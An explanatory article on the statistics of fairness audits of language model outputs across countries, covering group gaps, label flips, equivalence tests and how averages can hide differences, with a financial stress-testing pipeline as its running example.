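# Fairness audits of language model outputs across countries: what small group gaps show

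## What a group-gap audit measures

A fairness audit of a language model compares what the model produces for different groups, such as men and women, followers of different religions, or countries. The auditor collects many outputs for each group, turns each output into a number or a category, and checks how much the groups differ. Some systems now use a language model to write economic scenarios, risk scores or labels for several countries at once, and their developers publish such a comparison with the system. They argue that because the average risk figure is nearly the same for every country, the system neither favours nor penalises any of them. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) draws roughly this conclusion about the G7 economies, stating that small gaps suggest "no single country is systematically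 favoured or penalised" in measures of extreme loss.

That argument draws a conclusion about treatment from a premise about averages. Several steps lie between a country's name in a prompt and the average an auditor compares, and any of them can create or remove a difference between countries.

### From a prompt to a country average

Soleimani's pipeline is for stress testing, which estimates what a severe economic shock would do to a bank or a portfolio. For Italy, for example, the program builds a prompt that tells the model to act as a financial analyst and gives it a short profile of the country containing the International Monetary Fund's projections for growth, inflation and the interest rate. The prompt sometimes also includes profiles of similar countries and some recent headlines. It then asks for a severe but plausible scenario for a fixed future quarter. The model returns a structured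 record with a title, one number each for growth, inflation and the interest rate, a written rationale and a list of exposed sectors.

Before any averages are taken, a filter discards records with extreme values, such as inflation above 20%, and records whose numbers contradict one another without a credible explanation. The rest go to the scorer, which is whatever rule, model or person turns an output into a number or a category. Soleimani's scorer is a chain of formulas that converts the three numbers into shocks to asset returns, simulates a portfolio over 63 trading days (about one quarter), and divides the size of the bad outcomes by the same figure from a reference period. Italy's group average is the mean of up to 120 of these ratios, from thirty prompts, each with a different economic story, run under four settings.

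The result is a model-based risk metric, which is calculated from model outputs with a formula rather than observed like a recorded loss or a bank failure. Similar values for two countries do not by themselves show that the metric is right for either. The metric is also easy to misread, because one of Soleimani's two portfolios holds 60% US shares, 30% US Treasury bonds and 10% gold whichever country the scenario concerns. For that portfolio, the figure for Italy is the loss on an American portfolio during an Italian crisis.

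Each country label also comes with that country's own growth and inflation projections. If the results for Italy and Japan differ, the cause may be the projections, the filter, the way the formulas treat high and low inflation, or something the model associates with the country names. If the results do not differ, two of these influences may have cancelled each other out.

### VaR and CVaR

Two standard measures from finance usually describe the bad outcomes in this kind of system. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss at a chosen bad percentile. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), often called expected shortfall, is the average of all losses at least that large.

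If a portfolio's five largest losses in 100 simulated quarters are 6%, 7%, 9%, 12% and 16% of its value, its VaR at the 95% level is 6%, because it did better than that in the other 95. Its CVaR is the mean of the five losses, 10%. If the largest loss were 40% instead of 16%, the VaR would stay at 6% but the CVaR would rise to 14.8%. Two countries can therefore have the same VaR even though one country's scenarios contain far worse extremes.

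Dividing a simulated VaR or CVaR by its value in a reference period gives a multiple, which depends heavily on the period chosen. For the portfolio of shares, bonds and gold, Soleimani computed a reference VaR of 4.91% and a CVaR of 9.32% from the years 2000 to 2025, and 2.83% and 4.34% from the calmer years 2012 to 2019. A simulated VaR of 6% is therefore a multiple of 1.22 using the longer period and 2.12 using the calmer one.

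### The group gap

With two groups, the group gap is the difference between their averages. With more than two, auditors usually report the highest average minus the lowest. If m₁ to m_K are the averages of K groups, then

gap = max(m₁, …, m_K) − min(m₁, …, m_K).

The averages can be mean scores or rates. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rates using a measure called demographic parity difference. They had a language model play 20 invented people from each of several groups, with each person choosing between the same two actions. They then took the share of each group that chose a given action and subtracted the lowest from the highest. If 16 of 20 people chose to fill in a form online in the group with the highest share, and 9 of 20 did in the group with the lowest, the gap would be 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35.

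An auditor can also divide the lowest average by the highest, which can give a quite different impression from subtracting them. Rates of 2% and 4% differ by two percentage points, and so do rates of 92% and 94%, but the ratios are 0.50 and 0.98. The ratio has a practical advantage for risk multiples because the reference period cancels out. If one country has a simulated VaR of 6.0% and another has 5.7%, the gap between their multiples is 0.06 on Soleimani's long reference period and 0.11 on the calm period, but the ratio is 0.95 on both. A gap between multiples is therefore hard to judge without knowing which reference value the developer divided by.

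The highest value minus the lowest also leaves out most of the comparison between countries. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which country is highest. It ignores the countries in between. Six countries at 1.46 and one at 1.50 give the same gap as seven countries spread evenly from 1.46 to 1.50, although one country stands out only in the first case. The gap also tends to grow by chance as the number of groups increases, so a gap across seven countries is not directly comparable to a gap across two.

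The size of a gap is also not a good guide to how much people care about it. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 participants pairs of disparities and asked which one in each pair more deserved review. Participants gave less weight to size than to whether every simulated member of a group had made the same choice, which they took as a clear sign of stereotyping.

The ratio form comes from employment law. Four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set out the four-fifths rule in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An employer that hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7,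 which is below the threshold. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI, and New York City requires employers to report impact ratios, as Alexander and colleagues note. The federal rule is now in doubt. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law on job discrimination, and the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final step towards rescinding its part of them in November 2026. In machine learning, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, short documents that accompany a trained model, and encouraged developers to include results by subgroup. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, proposed fairness cards, which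 describe a fairness evaluation's method and its results for each group.

### Label flips

Many audits use categories instead of averages. A label flip is a change of category after the auditor alters the input. If the scorer labels VaR multiples of 1.5 or more "severe" and lower ones "mild", a move from 1.49 to 1.51 is a flip, but a larger move from 1.00 to 1.40 is not, because it doesn't cross the threshold.

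The term "group-gap audit" covers two different tests. In one, the auditor makes pairs of inputs that differ only in the group label, then measures the share of pairs that receive different categories. This share is the counterfactual flip rate, which *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports in an audit of 18 models. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) adds a sentence with the user's age, gender and nationality to each prompt and keeps the task description fixed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changes the patient's gender and first name but not the clinical content. Because a first name can carry information besides gender, a separate version changes only the gender word and the pronouns, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

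Even when two inputs differ only in the group, the answer can flip for unrelated reasons, because a language model may answer the same input differently on a second run. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore includes a check in which a model judged 500 cases twice under identical settings. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Instability Floors* that a flip rate can't be interpreted without this noise floor, the rate at which answers change for identical inputs.

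In the other test, the auditor keeps the country fixed and changes something that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompt. Few flips here mean that the output is robust to that change, but they don't show how countries compare. If a model labeled every Italian scenario "severe" and every Canadian scenario "mild", whatever the facts, rewording the prompts would produce no flips, while swapping the country names would flip every pair.

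Soleimani's pipeline switches news headlines on and off, which tests robustness to context. Such a test is hard to interpret because some news should change a forecast. For example, a headline about a failing bank is a good reason to change one, but a model that never reacted to such headlines would have no label flips. A report that label flips are rare therefore needs to state what the auditor changed.

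A flip count doesn't show which way the outputs changed. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs change category when the country name changes from Italy to Canada. All 20 could move from "severe" to "mild", or 10 could move each way. The flip rate is 20% in both cases, but only the one-way pattern puts Italy at a consistent disadvantage.

### Equal averages, equal treatment and equal accuracy

"No country is favoured or penalised" can mean at least three things. The average output may be the same for every country (demographic parity). The output for a given case may stay the same when only the country's name is changed. Or the outputs may be equally accurate, with errors against real events no larger or more one-sided for one country than for another. A group gap is direct evidence only about the first claim.

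A small invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model scores two shocks, each once for country A and once for country B. For each shock, the two prompts differ only in the country's name. Both shocks later happen in both countries, so each score can be compared with a recorded multiple.

| Shock | Country label | Model's VaR multiple | Category | Recorded multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
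| Bank failures | A | 1.6 | severe | 1.6 |
| Bank failures | B | 1.2 | mild | 1.6 |
| Energy shortage | A | 1.2 | mild | 1.2 |
| Energy shortage | B | 1.6 | severe | 1.2 |

Both countries average 1.4, and half of each country's outputs are "severe", so the gap is zero and the ratio is one. Yet changing the country name moves the figure by 0.4 and flips the category every time, so equal treatment fails as badly as it can with these numbers. The model is also less accurate about B, since it is right both times about A and wrong by 0.4 both times about B. Comparing B's average with the record would not reveal these errors, because B's recorded average is also 1.4.

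The model's errors for country B in the table are systematic, even though they balance out for users who need only the average over both shocks. Someone who relies on the model to prepare B for bank failures gets too low a figure every time.

If every country receives the same prompts and only the name differs, equal treatment of each case guarantees equal averages. Soleimani's prompts do not meet that condition because they include each country's own economic projections. A model unaffected by the names could still properly give a country in recession a different figure from a country in a boom. A 2026 revision of Soleimani's paper avoids the word "fairness" for the comparison, partly because it offers no argument that equal risk figures across the G7 would be desirable.

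Equal averages can themselves be an error. Suppose the recorded multiples had averaged 1.6 for A and 1.2 for B. A model that gave both countries 1.4 would have a gap of zero, but it would understate A's risk and overstate B's. Which country this harms depends on how the figures are used. A lender who trusted them would charge B too much, while a supervisor who trusted them would leave A with too little capital for the crisis it will actually face.

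## Statistical theory: how large a difference a small gap can rule out

The invented example gave each country two exact scores, but a real audit works from a sample. If a developer asks a model for 120 scenarios about Italy today and another 120 tomorrow, the two averages will differ a little, so part of any observed gap is due to chance. The true gap, which the auditor would find with unlimited outputs, can be much larger or smaller than the observed one.

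Auditors often report "no statistically significant difference" between groups. The phrase means that chance could easily produce a difference as large as the observed one even if the true difference were zero. The true difference may still be large. With only three scenarios per country, an auditor would rarely find a significant difference unless the bias was very large. Large samples cause the opposite problem. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that with enough data any non-zero gap becomes significant, including gaps well within what a regulator would accept.

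Readers often lack the numbers they need to judge a reported gap. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results were reported without any estimate of variability.

### The smallest difference an audit can detect

The standard error measures how much an average typically varies from one sample to the next. For n independent outputs with standard deviation s, it is s/√n. For a rate p, such as the share of scenarios with the label "severe", the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The difference between two independent averages has the standard error

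SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²),

which is about 1.4 times the standard error of either average if the two are equally precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out these formulas for evaluations that compare two language models on the same questions. They work the same way for one model and two countries.

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Luck will then put the observed difference below the threshold in half of all audits, and the auditor will miss it. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

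MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE.

In an audit with 120 outputs per country, where the model calls about 10% of scenarios "severe", each country's rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/120), or 2.7 percentage points. The difference between two countries has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the audit reliably detects only differences of about 11 points or more. A more exact calculation gives about 13, because a higher rate has a larger standard error. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, the model would call scenarios severe 50% more often for one country than for the other, and more than three out of four such audits would miss the difference.

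Detecting a smaller difference takes many more outputs because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. At a rate of 10%, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 560 outputs per country, and detecting 2 points takes about 3,500. Miller's example, which uses a different kind of score, takes 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points.

### The gap between seven equal countries

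With seven countries, the auditor does not choose in advance which two to compare. The highest-minus-lowest gap picks out the two extremes after the results are in, and these tend to be the countries that luck pushed furthest apart. The gap is therefore above zero even if the model treats every country identically. If the averages are independent and roughly normal, its expected size depends only on the number of groups and the standard error of a single group's average:

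| Number of equal groups | Expected gap, in standard errors of one average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 2.33 |
| 7 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 3.73 |

In the example with a 10% rate, seven identical countries would show an average gap of about 7 percentage points.

The same arithmetic applies to averages of risk multiples. In the revised version of Soleimani's stress-testing study, the VaR multiples for the portfolio of shares, bonds and gold have a standard deviation of 0.70, with about 120 outputs per country. If the outputs were independent, each country's average would have a standard error of 0.70/√120, or 0.064. With seven identical countries, the gap would then average 0.17 and would exceed 0.27 in about one audit in twenty. Soleimani reports a gap of 0.33 for that portfolio, which is more than chance would normally produce.

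Very small gaps are suspicious because chance alone usually produces larger ones. With these numbers, seven identical countries would show a gap of 0.04 or less in fewer than one audit in a thousand. Such a gap is probably the result of outputs that were not independent rather than an exceptionally fair model. The same prompts probably moved every country's average up and down together.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six measures of group differences, including the gap between the highest and lowest groups and the ratio of the two. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. They recommended the variance between groups instead, because its bias has an exact formula. On average, the variance of the observed group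 averages exceeds the true variance by the mean of the squared standard errors, which an auditor can subtract.

Auditors often use the bootstrap to put an interval around the result. It redraws the data at random many times to see how much the result changes, but the redrawing adds noise of its own. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no true differences, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero. After a second correction for the added noise, more than 99% of the intervals did.

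A single audit can understate the difference between two countries, even though the gap overstates differences on average. If the true difference were 0.15 and its standard error 0.09, the observed difference would be smaller than 0.05 in about one audit in eight.

### Shared prompts and near-repeats

Soleimani's outputs are far from independent because the same thirty prompts recur in all seven countries, each under four settings (with or without headlines, and with or without profiles of similar countries). Using the same prompts in every country makes comparisons between countries more precise than the formulas above suggest, but repeating each prompt under four settings makes them less precise.

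Suppose that a mild, a severe and an extreme prompt produce multiples of 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 for Italy and 3.1, 4.2 and 5.3 for Canada. If an auditor treats these as two separate samples, the average difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.86 and looks like noise. Yet Canada's figure is higher on every prompt. An auditor who subtracts prompt by prompt gets differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the standard error falls to 0.06. This is a paired analysis. Its variance, as Miller sets out, is

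Var(A − B) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n,

where n is the number of prompts and the covariance is large when the same prompts raise or lower both countries' scores.

In Soleimani's data, the prompt explains most of the variation in the multiples, largely because each prompt specifies how severe the recession should be. By a rough calculation from the published variance shares, removing the prompts' effect reduces the standard deviation from 0.70 to about 0.25. The gap that chance would produce among seven identical countries then falls from 0.17 to about 0.06.

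A test that wrongly treats two estimates as independent can miss discrimination. Huang and Hooker tested quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination, in which a rating factor stands in for race. Their test fits two regressions to the same premiums, one with race and one without, and measures how much the factor's coefficient shifts. The standard formula treats the regressions as independent and so overstates the standard error of the shift. With that formula, the test flagged none of the insurers. With the correct formula, the shift was significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded the threshold for practical importance. The data describe zip codes rather than individual customers, so they are better evidence about the formula than about any one insurer.

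Near-repeats cause the opposite error, because they make an average look more precise than it is. If the outputs come in sets of m and the correlation within each set is r, then n outputs are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With sets of four and a correlation of 0.9, 120 outputs are worth about 32. Soleimani's four settings seem to be near-repeats of this kind, since their average multiples differ by at most 0.03 for the main language model in the study. When Soleimani ran the whole experiment a second time, more than half of the individual growth figures came out identical. If four versions of a story carried no more information than one, the chance gap for seven identical countries would be about 0.12 rather than 0.06.

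The usual remedy is to compute clustered standard errors, which allow outputs from the same prompt to be correlated. Miller calculated them for two public tests using Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on a test that translates the same 250 maths questions into several languages, and three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Soleimani's revision also clusters by prompt, and the differences between countries are still far larger than chance would explain. The country names may not be the cause, because the economic projections in the prompts differ too.

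Repeating a prompt still helps because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Repetition does not remove the error that comes from which prompts the auditor happened to choose. For that reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, rather than single paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If they are 50% too small, an audit thought to detect differences of 11 points can detect only differences of 22 points or more. The calculations are decades old, and free software such as *evalci* (2026) now applies them to language model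 evaluations.

### Testing for equivalence

To claim that two countries receive nearly equal figures, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which presumes a meaningful difference unless the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use this kind of test for generic medicines, whose makers must show that the body absorbs them about as well as the original. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) adapts it to machine learning.

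The auditor first fixes an equivalence margin, δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. This has to happen before anyone sees the data. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least δ, and the auditor must reject two possibilities, each at the 5% level: that A exceeds B by δ or more, and that B exceeds A by δ or more. Knopov and Shvai give a short proof that this is the same as computing the 90% confidence interval,

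observed difference ± 1.645 × SE,

and checking that all of it lies between −δ and +δ. (With small samples, a slightly larger number replaces 1.645.) The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end.

Suppose the margin for a VaR multiple is 0.15. With a reference VaR of 4.9%, the margin is about 0.7% of the portfolio's value, or about $7 million on a $1 billion portfolio. The auditor observes a difference of 0.05 between Italy and Canada.

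| Analysis | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict at a margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs treated as independent | 0.09 | −0.10 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Outputs paired by prompt | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Equivalent |

An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in either row, but only the second row supports the claim that the difference is small. With a standard error of 0.02, the same difference would be both significant and equivalent, meaning real but too small to matter by this margin.

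Because an inconclusive result is not evidence of bias, Huang and Hooker propose three verdicts for a fairness audit instead of two: Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. Under their protocol the firm has to demonstrate that it complies, so it cannot pass just by having a small sample.

Some audits could never have passed because they had too few outputs. With 120 outputs per country and a rate of 10%, the 90% interval extends 6.4 percentage points on either side of the observed difference, so at a margin of 5 points the audit would be inconclusive even if the two observed rates were identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal, the auditor would need about 620 outputs per country.

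Knopov and Shvai describe a real case from Knopov's earlier work. Two training methods had accuracy scores within 0.006 of each other, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. With only two training runs per method, the chance of demonstrating equivalence was about 3%. Reaching 80% would have taken twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Relative Bias* (2025) compares a model's bias scores with those of several baseline models and sets the margin as a multiple of the spread among the baselines. If the baselines differ widely, a large deviation counts as equivalent. Such a margin reflects what is normal among models and provides little information about how large a deviation would harm people.

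*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support, which avoids having to choose one. In the example above, that margin would be 0.20 for the independent analysis and 0.12 for the paired one. This is probably the most useful single number to publish beside a small gap, because it shows how large a difference the audit has ruled out, and a bank and its supervisor can each compare it with their own tolerance.

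### Many countries and many subgroups

Seven countries make 21 pairs, and each pair is another chance of a false alarm. If all seven were identical and the auditor compared the highest with the lowest using the ordinary two-country test, the result would be significant about 44% of the time. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.04 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 to 3.9. In the example with a 10% rate, the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect rises from 11 points to about 15.

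The correction protects developers from false accusations but also makes real differences harder to find, so "no significant differences after correction" is weaker evidence of equality than the same statement without the correction. An equivalence test of the claim that all 21 pairs are within the margin needs no correction, because one wide interval is enough for the claim to fail. However, the test needs a larger sample, since all 21 intervals have to be narrow.

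The number of comparisons grows quickly when auditors look at combinations such as age, sex and nationality. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents methods for this situation, covering both certifying, which guarantees that a group's disparity is within a limit, and flagging, which picks out groups whose disparity exceeds it.

To certify bounds on group gaps, the method first computes how far each group's average is from a target, such as the average for everyone. It then redraws the data at random several hundred times and records the largest change in any group's figure each time, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these largest changes determines the margin of error around every group's estimate, and all the resulting bounds hold at once with about 95% confidence. The method accounts for overlap between groups (young women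 belong to both "young" and "women"), so it uses the data more efficiently than a Bonferroni correction.

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they set a looser standard for flagging, which limits the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are wrong). They tested the method on records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, they looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were wrongly rated high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whereas an earlier analysis had concentrated on race. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also separates assessing all subgroups together from flagging individual ones, and controls the share of false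 flags in the same way.

Certifying many groups takes a lot of data. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, the method certified about 15% of the groups that truly met the standard when the sample had 100 records, 41% with 400 and 71% with 1,600. In the smallest samples, most of the groups that were not certified did meet the standard.

### When an auditor observes no flips at all

An audit of 120 input pairs may find no flips, meaning no pair in which the output changed category. The usual standard error is then √(0 × 1/120) = 0, which wrongly implies certainty. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of observing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Zero flips in 120 pairs are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a bank that ran 10,000 such scenarios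 would expect about 250 flips.

Pooling countries can make the bound look tighter than it is for any one country. Zero flips in 840 pairs, 120 from each of seven countries, give a bound of about 0.4% for the overall rate, but a problem confined to Japan could still affect 2.5% of Japan's outputs. If Japan's 120 pairs were near-repeats, with thirty stories in four nearly identical versions each, the bound for Japan would be closer to 10%.

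A perfect record of success has the same limitation. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a way of adjusting decision thresholds that narrowed a group gap in all 48 runs. Their 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 93% to 100%, so the method could still fail in as many as about one run in fourteen.

### Three explanations for a clean result

KAISEN is mainly a study of audits themselves. Roy and colleagues argue that a report of no disparity looks the same whether there is none, the auditor tested the wrong thing, or the groups were too small to reveal one. To tell these cases apart, they built synthetic medical records in which they knew the truth. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models to predict who had the disease, and compared the models' error rates across 15 attributes, including age, race, income and insurance.

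The results for age are the clearest case of too little data. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group contained only about 30 patients with the disease, so the minimum detectable effect was 0.33. The audit could not reliably detect a gap of the size it observed, so the lack of significance does not show that the model is fair across age groups.

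Sample size also distorted the comparison between attributes. The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security (0.274 versus 0.185), but it was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while the food-security gap was significant for all of them. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, and the smaller food-security group had 123. The size of a gap was therefore only loosely related to how often it was significant, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable effect.

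These detection limits are rough. The gap between richer and poorer areas was significant for every disease even though it was below its limit of 0.67, probably because the formula uses only the smallest group while the test uses all of them. Even so, reporting "0.113, with a detection limit of 0.33" is much more informative than reporting "not significant".

Roy and colleagues studied what happens when a diagnostic tests the wrong columns. They distorted some columns in the records for disadvantaged patients so that the model misjudged these patients' risk. They then ran a diagnostic that changes selected columns and measures how much the prediction moves. With the right columns and only one problem present at a time, it classified all 144 cases correctly. With unrelated columns, it missed the planted problem in all 48 runs, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity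 to faulty disease labels in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that the columns were wrong, and a larger sample would not have helped.

These numbers come from artificial data and do not carry over to other systems, but auditors of those systems also risk testing the wrong thing. An auditor who compares average VaR multiples across countries can get a precise, correct answer without learning whether the written scenarios blame one country's banks and another country's trading partners for the same crisis.

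### How many queries an audit needs

Each output takes time and money to collect, so some researchers have looked for ways to estimate a group gap with fewer of them. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tested a method that actively chooses which texts to query. After collecting an initial batch of scores from the audited model, it trains two small models that both approximately reproduce them. One gives the largest group gap those scores allow, and the other gives the smallest. The method then queries the audited model on the texts where the two small models disagree most, adds the new scores, and repeats the process. The two estimates of the gap move closer together as scores accumulate.

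Hartmann and colleagues first tested active selection on a hate-speech detector in which they had planted a bias. They measured how much the groups differed in how well the detector ranked hateful comments above harmless ones. Estimating this difference to within 0.02 took 144 queries with active selection and 5,956 with ordinary sampling that balanced the groups. Estimating it to within 0.05 took 80 and 452 queries, respectively. On a second task, in which GPT-4.1-mini identified people's occupations from their biographies, a tolerance of 0.02 took 340 queries with active selection and 1,748 with ordinary sampling.

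The method saves many queries, but the reported errors are averages over 20 repetitions, so a single audit with 144 queries could be further off. The method also needs a large pool of texts with known correct answers, which don't exist for country scenarios about future crises. On the biography task, the true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate within the 0.02 tolerance could be wrong by nearly half the gap or more.

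In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could measure group gaps better with access to a model's internal workings. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different group gaps, then trained separate networks to estimate each gap, varying the number of queries (from 4 to 100), the size of the estimating network, and how much of the classifier's interior it could see. More queries and larger networks improved the estimates more than internal access did. The classifiers were far simpler than language models, but the result suggests that an outside auditor can measure a gap well without a company's trade secrets if the company allows enough queries.

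Internal access was decisive for a different task, detecting when a developer answers a query with the model's response to another input. This matters when an auditor calculates the gap from outputs the developer supplied, because the standard error accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for substituted answers.

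## Statistical theory: how averages and exclusions hide differences

More data reduces the part of a gap that comes from chance, but it does not recover what an average leaves out. Even if an auditor had unlimited outputs for every country and a scorer that never made mistakes, a gap of zero would prove only that the countries' averages are equal. The model could still consistently treat the countries differently, because very different sets of outputs can have the same average and some outputs are excluded from the average.

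### Errors in opposite directions

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, depending on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model scores country A correctly on two tasks but scores country B 10 points too high on credit risk and 10 points too low on political risk. If the two countries' correct averages are the same and each task supplies half the outputs, the gap between their measured averages is zero. If 80% of the outputs concern credit risk, B's average is 6 points too high, even though the model is the same.

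Nearly equal averages can hide large differences between real models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". With equal weight on questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost identical accuracy, at 69.3% and 69.2%. But Opus was right on 57% of the "yes" questions and 82% of the "no" questions, while Sonnet was right on 74% and 64%, so each model led by about 17 points on one type of question. The same arithmetic applies when the groups are countries instead of models.

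Hasan and colleagues therefore also report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. A small model, Qwen3 0.6B, had an overall accuracy of 55% because it said yes to nearly everything, but its floor was under 10%.

For countries, the most useful extra figure is the gap on each task, with its sign. An auditor who wants a single number can average the differences without their signs, as *HALF* (2025) does when it measures how far each group's results move from those for a neutral prompt. Differences of +10 and −10 then average 10 instead of zero. However, like the highest-minus-lowest gap, this average doesn't show which group is worse off and is inflated by chance.

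### Equal averages with different extremes

Two countries can have the same average risk score while extreme scores are far more common in one of them. Suppose the scores for both average 50 and follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 for country A and 15 for country B. A lender who flags every score of 80 or more will flag 0.13% of A's scenarios and 2.3% of B's, about 17 times the rate.

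The comparison changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | A flagged | B flagged | B minus A | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84.1% | 74.8% | −9.4 points | 0.89 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 9.4 points | 1.6 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 6.8 points | 4 |
| 80 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.1 points | 17 |

A developer who tested only a threshold of 50 would find equal averages and equal flag rates, but country A gets more flags at a threshold of 40 and country B gets more at 60.

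In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that both usual measures of demographic parity can hide differences between groups. These measures are the difference between average scores and the difference between the shares above a threshold. In one of their examples, the first group has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and the second has six scores of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.45 would select one member in five of the first group and everyone in the second.

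One of the measures they propose instead is the area between the groups' cumulative curves, which plot the share of each group at or below each score. For scores between 0 and 1, the area equals the average size of the gap in selection rates across all thresholds. In the example, thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 favour the second group and those between 0.5 and 0.9 favour the first, and each range contributes an area of 0.08. The difference in averages subtracts one area from the other and gives zero, whereas the new measure adds them and gives 0.16. The total area is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 15, it is about 4 points.

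Training a model to shrink the gap between groups' average scores can also hide differences between them. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on census employment data, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages ended up almost equal, but the two distributions were still clearly different.

Averaging can hide differences even in VaR and CVaR multiples, which measure extreme losses. Each multiple describes the bad outcomes within one scenario, and the audit averages the multiples over many scenarios. A country with 110 scenarios at 1.4 and ten at 2.6 averages 1.5, the same as a country whose scenarios are all at 1.5. The developer could reveal the difference by publishing the 95th and 99th percentiles for each country and the share of outputs above each threshold that a user is likely to apply.

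### Differences and ratios

If a model labels 1% of country A's scenarios severe and 2% of country B's, the gap is one percentage point, but B's rate is twice as high. Over 100,000 scenarios per country, B gets 1,000 more severe labels. If a supervisor investigates every severe scenario, B gets twice as many investigations. Reporting both rates, rather than only the gap or the ratio, shows that the label is rare and that B gets it twice as often.

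The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The shares of scenarios that are not severe are 99% and 98%, a ratio of 0.99, which would easily pass a test modelled on the four-fifths rule. The ratio of the severe rates in the same data is 0.5, which would fail.

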